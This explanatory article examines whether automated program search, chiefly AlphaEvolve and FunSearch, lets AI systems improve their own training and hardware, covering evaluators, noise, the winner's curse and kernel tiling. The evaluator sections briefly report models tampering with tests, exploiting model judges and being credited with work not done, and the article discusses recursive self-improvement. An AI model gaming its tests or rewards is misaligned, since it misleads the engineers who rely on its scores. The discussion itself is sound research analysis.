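# Can AI systems use automated search to improve their own training and hardware?

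## The search loop and the parts of AI development it can be aimed at

In automated program search, a computer proposes many versions of a program, scores each one and builds on the best. The question is whether AI systems can use this method to improve their own training and hardware. In a 2025 case, Google's Gemini language models, working through a coding agent called AlphaEvolve, found a 23% speedup for an operation used to train Gemini.

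Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the agent of the same name cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The agent uses a search loop, in which a program proposes candidates, an evaluator scores them automatically, and the candidates that survive shape the next round of proposals. A candidate is one proposed version of what is being improved, usually a piece of code. An evaluator is whatever produces the score, such as a timer, a test program, a simulator or another model. Programmers ran loops like this long before large language models (LLMs) existed, but an LLM can now write the proposals, and much of what goes into making an LLM is text that an LLM can edit.

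### What there is to edit

Automated search can change a language model's training data, architecture or training recipe. A change to the data might be a new filter, a few lines of code that select which web pages stay in the collection, or a different mixture of prose, mathematics and program code. The architecture is the arrangement of layers that perform the model's calculations. The training recipe governs how the model learns from the data and includes the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers in response to each error. The AlphaEvolve white paper, by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), illustrates an edit to both the architecture and the recipe. The LLM receives the code of an image classifier with three blocks of layers, raises the number to six, and in the same reply replaces the optimiser with a variant that discourages the network from memorising its examples.

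Kernels are low-level programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on an AI chip. An edit to a kernel normally reorganises the work without changing the result, for instance by splitting a large matrix multiplication into pieces of a different size. Scheduling software assigns jobs to machines in a data centre, and a change to it can be as small as a new formula for ranking the machines. Chip designs can also be edited as text, because engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog before anyone manufactures them. AlphaEvolve contributed to Google's own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), by deleting some unnecessary bits from one such description. The last part is the scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it prompts, tools and control flow. An edit there might make the model run its own tests before it submits an answer.

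These parts of AI development are similar to edit, but they differ greatly in what it takes to test whether an edit helped. Testing a kernel requires timing it on a chip, while testing an architecture requires a training run.

### One turn of AlphaEvolve

A human being sets the loop up. Novikov and colleagues describe the division of labour as the human defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve working out "How?", and the "What?" consists mainly of two pieces of code. One is a starting program, with comment lines that mark which blocks are open to change. It has to run, but it may be crude, with functions that merely return a constant. The other is an evaluation function *h*, which maps a candidate *x* to one or more numbers,

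*h*(*x*) = (*h*₁(*x*), …, *h*ₖ(*x*)),

where higher is better by convention, so that a running time would enter with a minus sign. For a mathematician who wants the largest possible graph with some property, *h* runs the candidate to generate a graph, checks that the graph has the property and returns its size. For a machine-learning problem *h* may have to train a model and measure how well it does.

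AlphaEvolve then repeats the following cycle. It draws a parent program from its database, along with several earlier programs as inspiration. It combines these programs, their scores and some standing instructions into a prompt, to which the user can add equations or relevant papers. The LLM responds with an edit in a fixed format that gives the exact lines to find and their replacements. The controller applies the edit to the parent to produce a child program, and the evaluator runs *h* on the child. The child and its scores then go into the database for use in later cycles. The version in the white paper used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a high volume of ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for an occasional better one. AlphaEvolve can also improve the prompt itself by having the LLM suggest instructions and evolving them in a separate database.

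An LLM that proposes nonsense does little damage in this arrangement. The nonsense fails to run, or scores badly, and the search moves on.

If the search always drew the highest-scoring program from the database, it would soon produce only small variations on one idea. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve combines two established techniques. The first, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program in each of many niches, not just the best overall; *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as traits that the system balances against the score. The second divides the programs into groups, called islands, that evolve separately, so a mediocre program with a promising idea does not have to compete immediately with the highest-scoring one.

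Novikov and colleagues tested whether parts of this system improve its results by removing or replacing them. On two mathematical problems, they compared the full system with a version that gave the LLM the same starting program every time. This version, which had no evolution, did worse on both. On one of the problems, they also replaced the mixture of LLMs with a single small one, and the results were again worse. They averaged over three runs of each setting. This is good evidence that the loop improves on repeated guessing, though neither problem involved AI engineering.

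Humans do more of the work than the split between "What?" and "How?" suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on the use of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered the system toward valid solutions. They often could not state in advance what they wanted, and worked it out by seeing unwanted results from the search.

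### Paying for the scores

Most candidates are poor, and fully evaluating them wastes computing time. AlphaEvolve therefore allows an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which a candidate reaches the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. If a full evaluation takes 100 hours of computing and a one-hour screening test removes nine candidates in ten, the average computing time per candidate falls from 100 hours to 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 hours. However, a cascade also discards any candidate that does poorly on the small test but would have done very well on the large one. This risk may be minor for a kernel, but it is serious for an architecture, where the small test uses a small model.

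Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on each new solution, provided that it spreads the work over many machines. Spreading the work matters because good results come from edits made on top of earlier edits. AlphaEvolve's program for finding faster matrix-multiplication algorithms took 15 successive mutations. If scoring each one had taken 100 hours on one machine, the whole chain would have taken 1,500 hours, or about two months. Dividing the work evenly over 100 machines would have cut that to 15 hours. AlphaEvolve also runs its parts asynchronously, so the LLMs keep writing candidates while earlier ones are being evaluated. It is designed to try as many ideas as possible per unit of computing, even if any single idea has to wait.

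### What changed after FunSearch

AlphaEvolve's direct predecessor was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to problems including the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of points in an *n*-dimensional grid, three points wide in every direction, with no three on a line. They wrote most of the program themselves, as a skeleton that adds points one at a time, always taking the permissible point with the highest priority. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that gave every point a priority of zero. It repeatedly prompted the LLM with two earlier versions of that function, the worse one first, to get a third. The programs were kept in separate populations, called islands, and the system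 periodically emptied the worse half of these and restocked each from a top program of a surviving island. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

Novikov and colleagues set the two systems side by side:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code under evolution | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
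| One evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| LLM samples | millions | thousands |
| Larger LLMs | no benefit | better results |
| Prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

This is a developer's summary of how its two systems typically behave, not a controlled experiment, but the differences are large. The difference in sample count probably matters most for AI development. At 100 computing hours per evaluation, a million samples would take 100 million hours, while a few thousand would take a few hundred thousand hours, which a large company can supply. So *h* can now include training a small model, whereas FunSearch was limited to problems that an ordinary processor could score in minutes.

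FunSearch's results hardly depended on which LLM wrote the code, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues observed, so a better LLM would not have improved its search. A better LLM does improve AlphaEvolve's search, as the row on larger LLMs shows. The hope that AI systems will improve the search that improves AI systems depends on this link.

Other groups have since built open-source systems along similar lines, among which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve.

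### From proof to trial

The classic statement of this old hope is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by the statistician I. J. Good, which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Many people have questioned this conclusion, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, notes in his study of how fast such growth might go. Good's premises show that the machine could produce a better successor, but not that each successor will improve on the last by as much as the one before, and an explosion needs something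 like that. They also don't explain how the machine would tell a better design from a worse one.

On that last point the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the strictest possible answer: the machine must prove it. His Gödel machine is a theoretical design whose initial program contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards *r* from the present time *t* to the end of the machine's life *T*:

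*u* = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) ].

The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds such a pair, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search for a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that waiting would not give higher utility. This is why Schmidhuber can show that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

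The drawback is that the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges this but is not worried by it, arguing that where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That is plainly wrong about engineering, since engineers adopt a new optimiser because it did better in trials, without a proof that it had to.

Search by trial was already well established when Schmidhuber wrote. Genetic programming randomly mutates and recombines a population of programs and keeps those that score best. According to Novikov and colleagues, the method's weakness was that people had to design the mutations by hand, and these took little account of what the code was for. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead use an LLM, trained on a great deal of code, to make changes that a competent programmer might make. However, they lack the Gödel machine's guarantee. A trial covers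 only the cases it runs, so a search loop can keep a change that scored well by luck or one that does harm in cases the evaluator did not test.

### Self-targeting and recursion

A search loop is self-targeting when someone aims it at a component used to build, train or run AI systems, including the system that does the searching. The Gemini kernel is such a component. The encryption work mentioned above comes close but does not qualify. In that work, AlphaEvolve edits code for the same TPUs on which Google trains its models, but the code computes on data without decrypting it, and making it faster does not make any model cheaper to train.

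A self-targeting search may still produce only a one-off improvement, which leaves the search no better at finding the next one. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of computing capacity on average, is a fair example. Its circuit edit on the TPU barely counts as even a one-off improvement, because other design tools later in the process independently found the same redundancy, so the finished chip would presumably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

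Recursive self-improvement requires much more: each round's gains must make the system better at producing the next round's gains. An agent that edited its own scaffold, and thereby became better at editing scaffolds, would meet the definition for as long as the effect lasted, and researchers have built agents that attempt this. A search can also build on its earlier results without recursive self-improvement. In many of its mathematical searches, AlphaEvolve evolved a sequence of search programs, each of which started from the best construction its predecessor had found. The constructions got better from round to round, but the LLM that wrote the search programs did not change. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also write in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer reviewed, that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. In their judgement, existing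 systems do improve the way they produce later updates in limited settings, but nobody has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

The kernel result is hard to classify because it creates only a weak feedback loop. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and searches better when Gemini improves, and it has made Gemini quicker to train. But finishing training 1% sooner doesn't make the model itself better, so it helps the next search only if Google uses the saving to improve the model. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. They suggest a more direct route, still a proposal in May 2025, of training the next generation of base models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help.

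### Amdahl's law

How much a faster part is worth to the whole follows from a rule in computer architecture known as Amdahl's law. Let a process take one unit of time, and let *a* be the share of that time that goes to the part under improvement. If this part becomes *s* times as fast, it takes *a*/*s*, while everything else still takes 1 − *a*. Hence

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

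If an operation accounts for a fifth of training time, doubling its speed makes training 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 1.11, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast version would bring the total speed-up only to 1.25, because the other four fifths of the work would take as long as before. Each further doubling of the same operation's speed also helps less. After the first doubling, the operation accounts for a ninth of the remaining time, so a second doubling speeds up training by about 6%. The same arithmetic explains how making a kernel 23% faster can shorten a training run by only 1%.

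One can apply Amdahl's law to AI development as a whole by letting *a* stand for the share of the work that search loops can speed up. The time spent manufacturing chips, waiting for long training runs and deciding what to build next then limits the overall speedup, however fast the loops become. This limit holds only if the parts run one after another and the amount of work stays fixed, as the law assumes. An architecture that learned as much from half the data would break the assumption of fixed work by removing work from the training run. A laboratory that saves a tenth of its computing time will probably train a larger model rather than finish early, and the law does not measure the value of the larger model.

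## What an automatic evaluator must provide

Amdahl's law gives the value of a faster part to the whole, but a search loop needs an evaluator to measure whether the part is faster. A task is verifiable if a program can score its results automatically, with few resources, and in close agreement with what people want. Tasks vary widely in how well they meet this standard. Timing a kernel takes seconds and measures almost exactly what its users care about. A small training run takes hours, and its result may not hold for a large model. Verifiability also depends on what information the checker has. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post inspired partly by AlphaEvolve, gives the example of competition mathematics, where checking an answer is trivial with the answer key but, without it, almost as hard as solving the problem.

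### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei made a general claim of this, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His law holds that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
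2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: the checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the score ranks many solutions to one problem, where a bare pass or fail would not.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This supports the law less than it seems to, because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. As Wei also says, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The law is also hard to disprove because it covers only "solvable" tasks, and one can always claim that a verifiable task that defeats AI had no solution. The law is better read as a rule of thumb that developers can turn computing power into progress where a good score exists.

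Wei considers AlphaEvolve perhaps the best public example. One of the problems it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, has all five properties. Wei observes that AlphaEvolve can safely "overfit" to such a problem, because nobody needs the answer to work anywhere else. Overfitting is rarely safe in self-targeting, because engineers will run a new kernel on data that the search never saw and use a new optimiser to train models that do not exist yet.

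Self-targeting therefore needs a score with two further properties. It must predict performance in real use, and it must still do so when a search picks the best of thousands of candidates. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper on training coding agents, requires much the same properties, which it calls faithfulness and robustness. It adds a third, scalability, and argues that most existing evaluators have only two of the three.

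### What goes wrong when one property is missing

Even if a simulator can quickly and accurately predict how long each job in a data centre will wait, there may be no agreed score for a search to optimise when it looks for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. A team that runs many small experiments wants short jobs to go first, while the team training the next large model wants the opposite. A simulator can't determine how much each team's waiting time should count. Someone has to decide that, and the search will optimise for the chosen weighting whether or not it is wise.

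A search loop can have fast evaluations without scalable ones, or the reverse. Suppose a search for the best operating voltage for an AI chip scores each voltage by how long the chips last. An engineer could test thousands of voltages in parallel, on batches large enough to average out luck, but each result would take years. Parallel testing does not shorten a chain of successive edits. At three years each, the 15 mutations behind AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program would have taken 45 years. Cooling settings for a data centre can be tested quickly but not in parallel. The building's power use might settle within ten minutes of a change, but with only one building, testing 3,000 candidates would take about three weeks, however many computers were writing proposals. Wei's limit of a few seconds is stricter than necessary, since AlphaEvolve can work with evaluations that use 100 hours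 of computing.

Other programs running on the same machine can add enough noise to make a kernel's timing unreliable. If a typical timing is off by 3% and most real improvements are 1%, timing two kernels once each is weak evidence of which is faster. Averaging nine timings of each kernel cuts the typical error to 1% but takes nine times as long.

A proof checker for software may have every property an automatic evaluator needs except a continuous reward. It rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense, so a search that starts far from a correct proof gets no signal about which failed attempts came closest. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training a model to repair the annotations that a checker needs to verify a program. At the start, the checker accepted only 3.1% of the model's attempts on held-out problems. The model also earned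 partial credit for each part of a proof that went through, and the acceptance rate rose to 68.8%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that partial credit can also increase when code merely compiles or when changes make the problem easier.

A threshold throws information away even when the measurement behind it is continuous. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the reward for making a software library faster is

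*r* = *c* · *v*,

where *c* is 1 if the library's outputs are correct and *v* is 1 if its speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution. Otherwise each is 0. This is a reasonable way to examine an agent, but a search loop would do better with *c* · *s*, where *s* is the speed-up itself. A candidate that triples the speed would then rank above one that doubles it, and an incorrect candidate would still score zero.

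The remaining two properties are harder to check from inside the search loop. A program can time a kernel precisely, on the right chip, using matrices of a size that the company's models never need. The score then meets all of Wei's criteria but gives almost no information about the next training run. A score can also stop matching reality. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes web-agent evaluators that compare answers with a stored copy of the web, which may have gone out of date. It also describes rewards based on a logged summary of an agent's work, which can credit the agent with work it did not do.

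Finally, a correctness test that is excellent evidence for kernels engineers write in good faith may be unreliable when a search generates thousands of candidates. Suppose the test runs each kernel on 100 fixed inputs, and one candidate in a thousand skips necessary work in a way that those inputs do not reveal. The chance of getting at least one such candidate is about 1% in a batch of ten and 95% in a batch of 3,000. Skipping work saves time, so the faulty kernel may well have the best score. This can happen by chance, even if no LLM has learned to exploit tests, although the Qwen Team reports that stronger models do find ways to tamper with them.

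### What noise costs

The cost of noise can be calculated for a simple case. Let *q* be a candidate's true gain over the current version, and let the evaluator return the score

*y* = *q* + *e*,

where *e* is the error. Assume that *q* and *e* both follow normal distributions with mean zero, with standard deviations σq and σe. Assume also that the errors are independent of the true gains and of one another. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σq² + σe²), and the best of *N* scores is on average

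*m*(*N*) · √(σq² + σe²).

Here *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows how to calculate it by numerical integration:

*m*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*.

The integral adds up the cases in which one draw equals *x*, with density φ(*x*), and each of the other *N* − 1 falls below it, with probability Φ(*x*). The result is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

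Some of the winner's score is luck. With normal distributions, the expected true gain of a candidate with score *y* is *y* · σq²/(σq² + σe²), so a noisier evaluator means a larger discount. Applying this discount to the expected best score gives

expected true gain of the winner = *m*(*N*) · σq² / √(σq² + σe²).

If true gains and errors both have a standard deviation of 1%, the discount is one half:

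| Candidates | Apparent gain of the winner | True gain of the winner | Gain with a noiseless evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

A noiseless evaluator would reach a gain of 2.3% with about 56 candidates, so the noise here wastes most of the search. More noise raises the reported gain and lowers the real one. If σe rises to 3%, the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates appears to gain about 10% but really gains about 1%. Even if every candidate has no real gain, so that σq is zero, a σe of 1% makes the top scorer of 1,000 appear to gain 3.2%.

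An unbiased evaluator can still overstate the gains from a search. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that when a decision maker chooses the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average fall short of the estimate, even when all the estimates are unbiased. Statisticians also call this the winner's curse. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a search loop for prompts, acknowledges that its cumulative gain of 29.4% is too optimistic for this reason, and discounts the gain from each cycle according to how noisy it is.

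*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, distinguishes overstating the winner's gain from choosing the wrong winner. With 1,000 candidates in the worked case, the score overstates the winner's gain by 2.3 percentage points, an error that a fresh test of the winner corrects. The search also usually picks a candidate other than the best, so it gains 2.3% instead of the 3.2% the best would have given. A fresh test of the winner does not recover this loss of almost one percentage point. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference on the statistics of extremes, adds that unless score and truth are perfectly correlated, the chance that the top scorer is the true best falls towards 1/*N* as the number of candidates, *N*, grows.

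An engineer with enough computing time for 1,000 measurements can measure 250 candidates four times each instead of 1,000 candidates once. This halves the error and raises the winner's expected true gain from 2.3% to 2.5%, even though the search tries fewer ideas.

### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that errors are independent is the least realistic of these. Candidates usually face the same test questions, so if the current version happens to do badly on them, every candidate's improvement is overstated. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classifying text and solving school mathematics problems, and kept a rewrite if it scored better than the previous version. Between 40% and 56% of the error variance in a measured gain was shared by all the rewrites in a generation.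 This shared error does not change how the rewrites rank against each other, but it misstates the winner's lead over the current version.

Errors shared by a whole family of candidates do more harm. If a test suite omits a case, every candidate that fails on it gets the same undeserved score, and so do its descendants. Repeating the test cannot average out this error, because the error recurs each time.

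Loops also tend to reuse one test set throughout, so lucky results accumulate. In Hu and Tang's main study, whose design they fixed in writing beforehand, the final score on a reused set of 16 questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With a reused set of 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. On a task of classifying bank customers' questions, GEPA with 16 questions reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. When they started GEPA from its own best program, it reported a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

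A larger test set made GEPA's reports more accurate but did not improve its results. The smaller set was so much cheaper that GEPA could try many more candidates for the same money, which apparently made up for the noise. MIPROv2 is a tool that chooses from a largely fixed pool of instructions, so a larger set could not reduce the number of candidates it tried. With the larger set, its real gain on one task rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. Hu and Tang ran these experiments on instructions and fairly small models, and did not test loops that edit code.

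The assumption that the average candidate neither helps nor harms is too optimistic as well. After the first rewrite, which often helped, only 4% to 39% of Hu and Tang's rewrites were improvements. If the average candidate in the worked case made things worse by 3%, the best of 1,000 would still appear to gain 1.6%, but on average it would really lose 0.7%. A loop that keeps whatever scores better would adopt it. With independent errors, Hu and Tang's model recommends accepting a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

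−μ · σe²/σq²,

where μ is the average true gain, which in this case means a threshold of 3%. Yet none of the stricter acceptance rules that they tried beat simple keep-if-better over whole runs. One possible reason is that a version that has won by luck keeps its inflated score and is hard to replace, which already makes the simple rule more cautious.

Real gains may not follow a normal distribution. A few of the rewrites were disastrous, and Hu and Tang's normal model overstated the reliability of scores where such extreme effects were common. Measurement errors can also be extreme. If a timer occasionally fails and returns an impossibly short time, a search over thousands of candidates will run into that failure and rank the affected candidate first.

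The protection that takes the fewest resources is a test that the search never uses. Hu and Tang scored the starting version and the current version on 64 fresh questions, using a tenth of the resources that the search took. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which they estimate would take a few hundred fresh questions.

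### Is checking easier than producing?

Verifier's law rests on the idea that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Wei also gives the example of a website such as Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which anyone can quickly see is working. Computer science has a formal version of this idea, the conjecture that P ≠ NP. NP is roughly the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and most experts believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato give a precise sense in which finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking them.

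In the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. Checking looks easy in NP because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt (Scientific American, *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?*).

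One reply was that this compares an easy case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. It is hard to decide whether a pile of sand 6.0000001 inches tall is more than six inches tall, but whoever receives it can ask for a taller one, which is easy to make. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program that is too confusing to judge. Another reply was that the producer should supply evidence along with the program. As the newsletter Computer Things explains, if the producer says that a program halts within a certain number of steps, the checker can run it for that many steps to see whether it does.

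Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when it has to cover every possible input, especially when there is an adversary. Sending back doubtful cases does not help against someone looking for faulty work that seems fine. In his view, it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a piece of software is secure. His critic agreed about arbitrary software but pointed out that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it, so AI systems could help people check the work of other AI systems. Another commenter objected that confirming individual flaws never shows that none are left.

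Wentworth took the argument further in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), saying that for most practical problems nobody can write down the test. A shopper cannot specify a calculation that picks out the best fridge for their long-term values, and a company buying code may find it as much work to state its requirements formally as to write the code. One commenter replied that the difficulty of stating a problem is separate from the difficulty of checking an answer. Another explained that producing an answer can be easier than checking one, because a producer can keep to methods they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives.

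The replies to Wentworth are partly right about search loops. A loop does not need a checker that works for every possible program, because it can discard any candidate it cannot check and lose only some good ideas. Engineers can also restrict what the search may edit. If it can change only how a kernel divides its matrices into pieces, every candidate carries out the same multiplication, apart from small rounding differences. But if the search can rewrite the whole kernel, somebody has to establish that the result is correct on all inputs, which is the situation that worried Wentworth. Selecting the fastest of thousands of kernels can also exploit flaws in a weak test, much as an adversary would.

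An automated search needs an evaluator that takes little enough time and compute to run thousands of times, even if checking a candidate is easier than producing one. Training a large model may be much easier than inventing a better architecture, but no company can afford to train one for every candidate architecture.

The Qwen Team goes further than Wentworth and claims that, for today's coding agents, generating a complex solution is now easier than reliably checking it, the reverse of the old intuition. It concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a model improves. This is plausible when the goal is whatever a user had in mind, because a test captures that only in part. But it is not true of evaluators like the one in the hexagon problem, where the score is the goal and a better model has no gap between the two to exploit.

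### An ordering of evaluators

One can rank evaluators by how much doubt their scores leave about the real result. This ranking doesn't reflect how long they take to run. A language model can give an opinion in seconds, while a training run takes hours or weeks. The ranking also assumes that each evaluator is a good one of its kind, because an engineer learns more from a careful simulation than from an exact timing of the wrong workload.

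Proofs and exact checks leave the least doubt. A computer can confirm that 11 hexagons fit inside a larger one, and a wrong arrangement will fail the check however many candidates the search tries. A proof can also cover all inputs, which a finite set of trials normally cannot. But it establishes only the statement that someone chose to prove. *SEVerA* (2026) describes a method for evolving agents with proofs about their behaviour, and its guarantee depends on axioms that the user provides. For many changes, such as a new optimiser, no useful proof is available, which was the drawback of the Gödel machine.

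Direct measurement comes next, such as timing a kernel on the chip that will run it. The results can still be mistaken because of noise, which repetition reduces, or because the test differs from ordinary use. Selecting the candidates with the best measurements also inflates the results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Meta, which compares versions of its products in randomised trials. The effects of versions that do well enough to be launched are often overestimated, even though the trials measure them directly.

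Simulation replaces the real machine with a model of it, which helps when a real trial would be slow, expensive or risky. If the simulator leaves out something that matters, every run will have the same error, and a search may favour candidates that do well only because of the omission.

Trial training runs are necessary when a candidate changes how a system learns. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators in robotics, describes Eureka, a system in which an LLM writes reward functions for training robots. Eureka trains a controller with each candidate function and ranks the candidates by how well the controllers perform the actual task, so a function cannot rank highly just by producing high rewards. Eureka's reward functions did better than human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. For a large language model, the trial usually has to use a much smaller model as a proxy,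 and developers must choose a size that is practical to train and still informative. Results also vary randomly between training runs, and repeating the small run does not show whether its result will hold at full size.

Judgement by a model or a person leaves the most doubt, but it can assess qualities that no one has managed to turn into a test, such as whether a research question is worth pursuing. According to the Qwen Team, model judges are cheap to run and can capture much of what a user wants, but a model that trains against them can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Human experts are harder to fool but far too slow to assess thousands of candidates. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests relying on judgement less by breaking a problem into parts that have stronger checks of their own. For instance, an agent could measure how fast the code for a new architecture runs and leave only the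 quality of the trained model to a less certain test.

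## Kernels and training code, where speed can be measured directly

Much of the published work on kernels concerns matrix multiplication and attention, two operations that take up a large part of a language model's computing time. Attention is the step that determines how strongly each word in a text affects the others.

### Why tiling changes the speed

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, the kernel has to bring them from a large, slow memory into a small, fast one beside the arithmetic circuits. This can take longer than the multiplication. Suppose a kernel multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*. Each of the *n*² entries of the answer is a sum of *n* products, so there are *n*³ multiplications. A kernel that fetched both numbers for each multiplication would fetch 2*n*³ numbers, although *A* and *B* together contain only 2*n*².

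Tiling avoids most of these fetches. The kernel cuts the matrices into square tiles, *b* numbers wide, and loads one tile of *A* and one of *B*. It does all the multiplications that pair numbers from those two tiles before it loads the next two tiles. Each number it loads takes part in *b* multiplications, so the total number of fetches falls to 2*n*³/*b*. For *n* = 4,096, tiles 128 wide reduce the total from about 137 billion to about 1.1 billion.

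Larger tiles need fewer fetches, but the fast memory must hold a tile of *A*, a tile of *B* and the matching part of the answer at once. Some tile sizes also fit a matrix badly. If a matrix has 130 rows and the tiles have 128, the kernel needs a second row of tiles for the last two rows. The best size therefore depends on the shape of the matrices. According to Novikov and colleagues, it also depends on the shapes that the chip's circuits handle best, the memory that neighbouring operations need and details of the compiler, which translates code for the chip.

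### AlphaEvolve's tiling experiment

Engineers used to choose tile sizes either by timing many sizes for each matrix shape or by writing a heuristic, a rule that takes any shape and returns a tile size. Timing interrupted research and had to be repeated whenever a shape changed, while writing a heuristic took months of expert work. Google used AlphaEvolve to search for a better heuristic for an important matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini.

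Novikov and colleagues collected real input shapes from the kernel's users. They gave half to the search and held out the other half for testing. The evaluator timed the kernel with each candidate heuristic on real TPUs. It did not have to check the kernel's answers, because changing only the tiling could affect the kernel's speed but not its correctness.

The best heuristic AlphaEvolve found made kernels 23% faster on average than the heuristic experts had designed, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, and Google now uses the heuristic in production. Novikov and colleagues give the 23% as an average across all kernels, not for the held-out half alone. They also don't say whether they measured the 1% directly or calculated it from the kernel's speed.

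These two figures imply how much of the training time the kernel used. By Amdahl's law, making a part *s* times as fast saves a fraction *a*(1 − 1/*s*) of the total time, where *a* is the part's share. If 23% faster means 1.23 times as fast, then

*a* = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.05.

So the kernel took about 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. This share is an estimate from rounded published figures, not a measurement by Google. If the true saving in training time was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share was between about 3% and 8%. In either case, AlphaEvolve has already saved nearly a fifth of the time that could be saved on this kernel. To make training much faster, a search would have to improve many other kernels too.

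### When the search edits the calculation

In another experiment, Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve directly edit compiler-generated code for an attention kernel, along with the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and handles its outputs. The kernel belonged to a model that runs at scale on graphics processing units (GPUs). The compiler had already translated the code into a lower-level form and optimised it heavily. That form is meant to help developers find faults, not for them to edit. AlphaEvolve's edits could change how fast the code ran, but they could also introduce errors by changing what it calculated.

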